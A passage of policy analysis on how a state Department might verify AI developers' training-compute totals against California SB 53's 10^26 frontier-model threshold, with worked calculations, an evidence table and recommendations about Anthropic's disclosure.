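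The counting rule could change the answer. Suppose Halden trains a model on 30,000 chips for 80 days. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second at most, and the training program uses 40 percent of that capacity:

30,000 × (80 × 86,400 seconds) × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 8.3×10^25 operations

Reinforcement learning adds 1.0×10^25 operations, for a total of 9.3×10^25, just below the threshold. Six months later, Halden releases an update that took another 1.5×10^25 operations. Under SB 53, the updated model has a total of 1.08×10^26 and counts as a frontier model. If Halden counted only the new work, it would report 1.5×10^25 and appear far below the threshold.

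Next, the Department should compare the total with an estimate based on parameters and training tokens. If the chip records are right, the two methods should give similar answers for the original training run. A model with 400 billion parameters and 34.5 trillion tokens would need 6 × (4×10^11) × (3.45×10^13), or about 8.3×10^25 operations, so Halden's two records would agree. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines for providers describe both methods and accept an estimate accurate to within 30 percent. With that margin, a reported figure above about 7.7×10^25 could mean a true total above 10^26, so the Department should check models in that range most closely.

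| Question | Evidence to ask for | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does "most" include? | A list of 2026 releases, each marked above or below 10^26 | Anyone, against public release dates |
| Does each total include earlier models and later training? | A record of which model each release was built on, with the compute for each stage | An evaluator with access to internal records |
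| Are the totals accurate? | Chip logs, parameter counts and token counts | An evaluator, using both methods |
| Is Anthropic unusual? | The same list from OpenAI, Google and other large developers | The Department |

SB 53 gives the Department no express power to demand these records, so it would have to ask for them. Anthropic might well refuse to publish them, since it treats compute information as commercially sensitive. But METR has already seen some of the company's internal data on training compute and, with Anthropic's permission, could confirm or dispute each "above" or "below" without revealing the totals. METR would have to say whether its data covered every model on the list, and the Department should report METR's ties to AI company staff alongside its answer.

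The Department also shouldn't assume that the law would punish a false answer. SB 53 bans false statements about catastrophic risk and about a large developer's compliance with its own framework, and a compute figure in a blog post might concern neither.

Anthropic's motives don't settle the matter. A model that falls below the threshold could avoid some legal duties, which is a reason for suspicion. But Anthropic had proposed a lower threshold in June, and its disclosure strengthens the case for one. The Department can consider both facts and still ask for the records.

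These checks are unlikely to be finished by 1 January, but some recommendations don't depend on the result. If Anthropic's statement is true, the 10^26 threshold misses important models, and if it is false or can't be confirmed, the state doesn't know which models its law covers. In either case, the Department could recommend that developers report their training compute to the state confidentially, using the same counting rule. SB 53 directs the Department to favour definitions that people other than the developer can verify, and these reports would at least give officials something to check.

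A recommendation to lower the threshold or add a capability test needs more support, because it would extend the law to companies it doesn't cover now. In its first report, the Department could label Anthropic's statement as unverified and list the questions it has asked. It could then give legislators the answers when they arrive, without waiting for the next annual report in January 2028.
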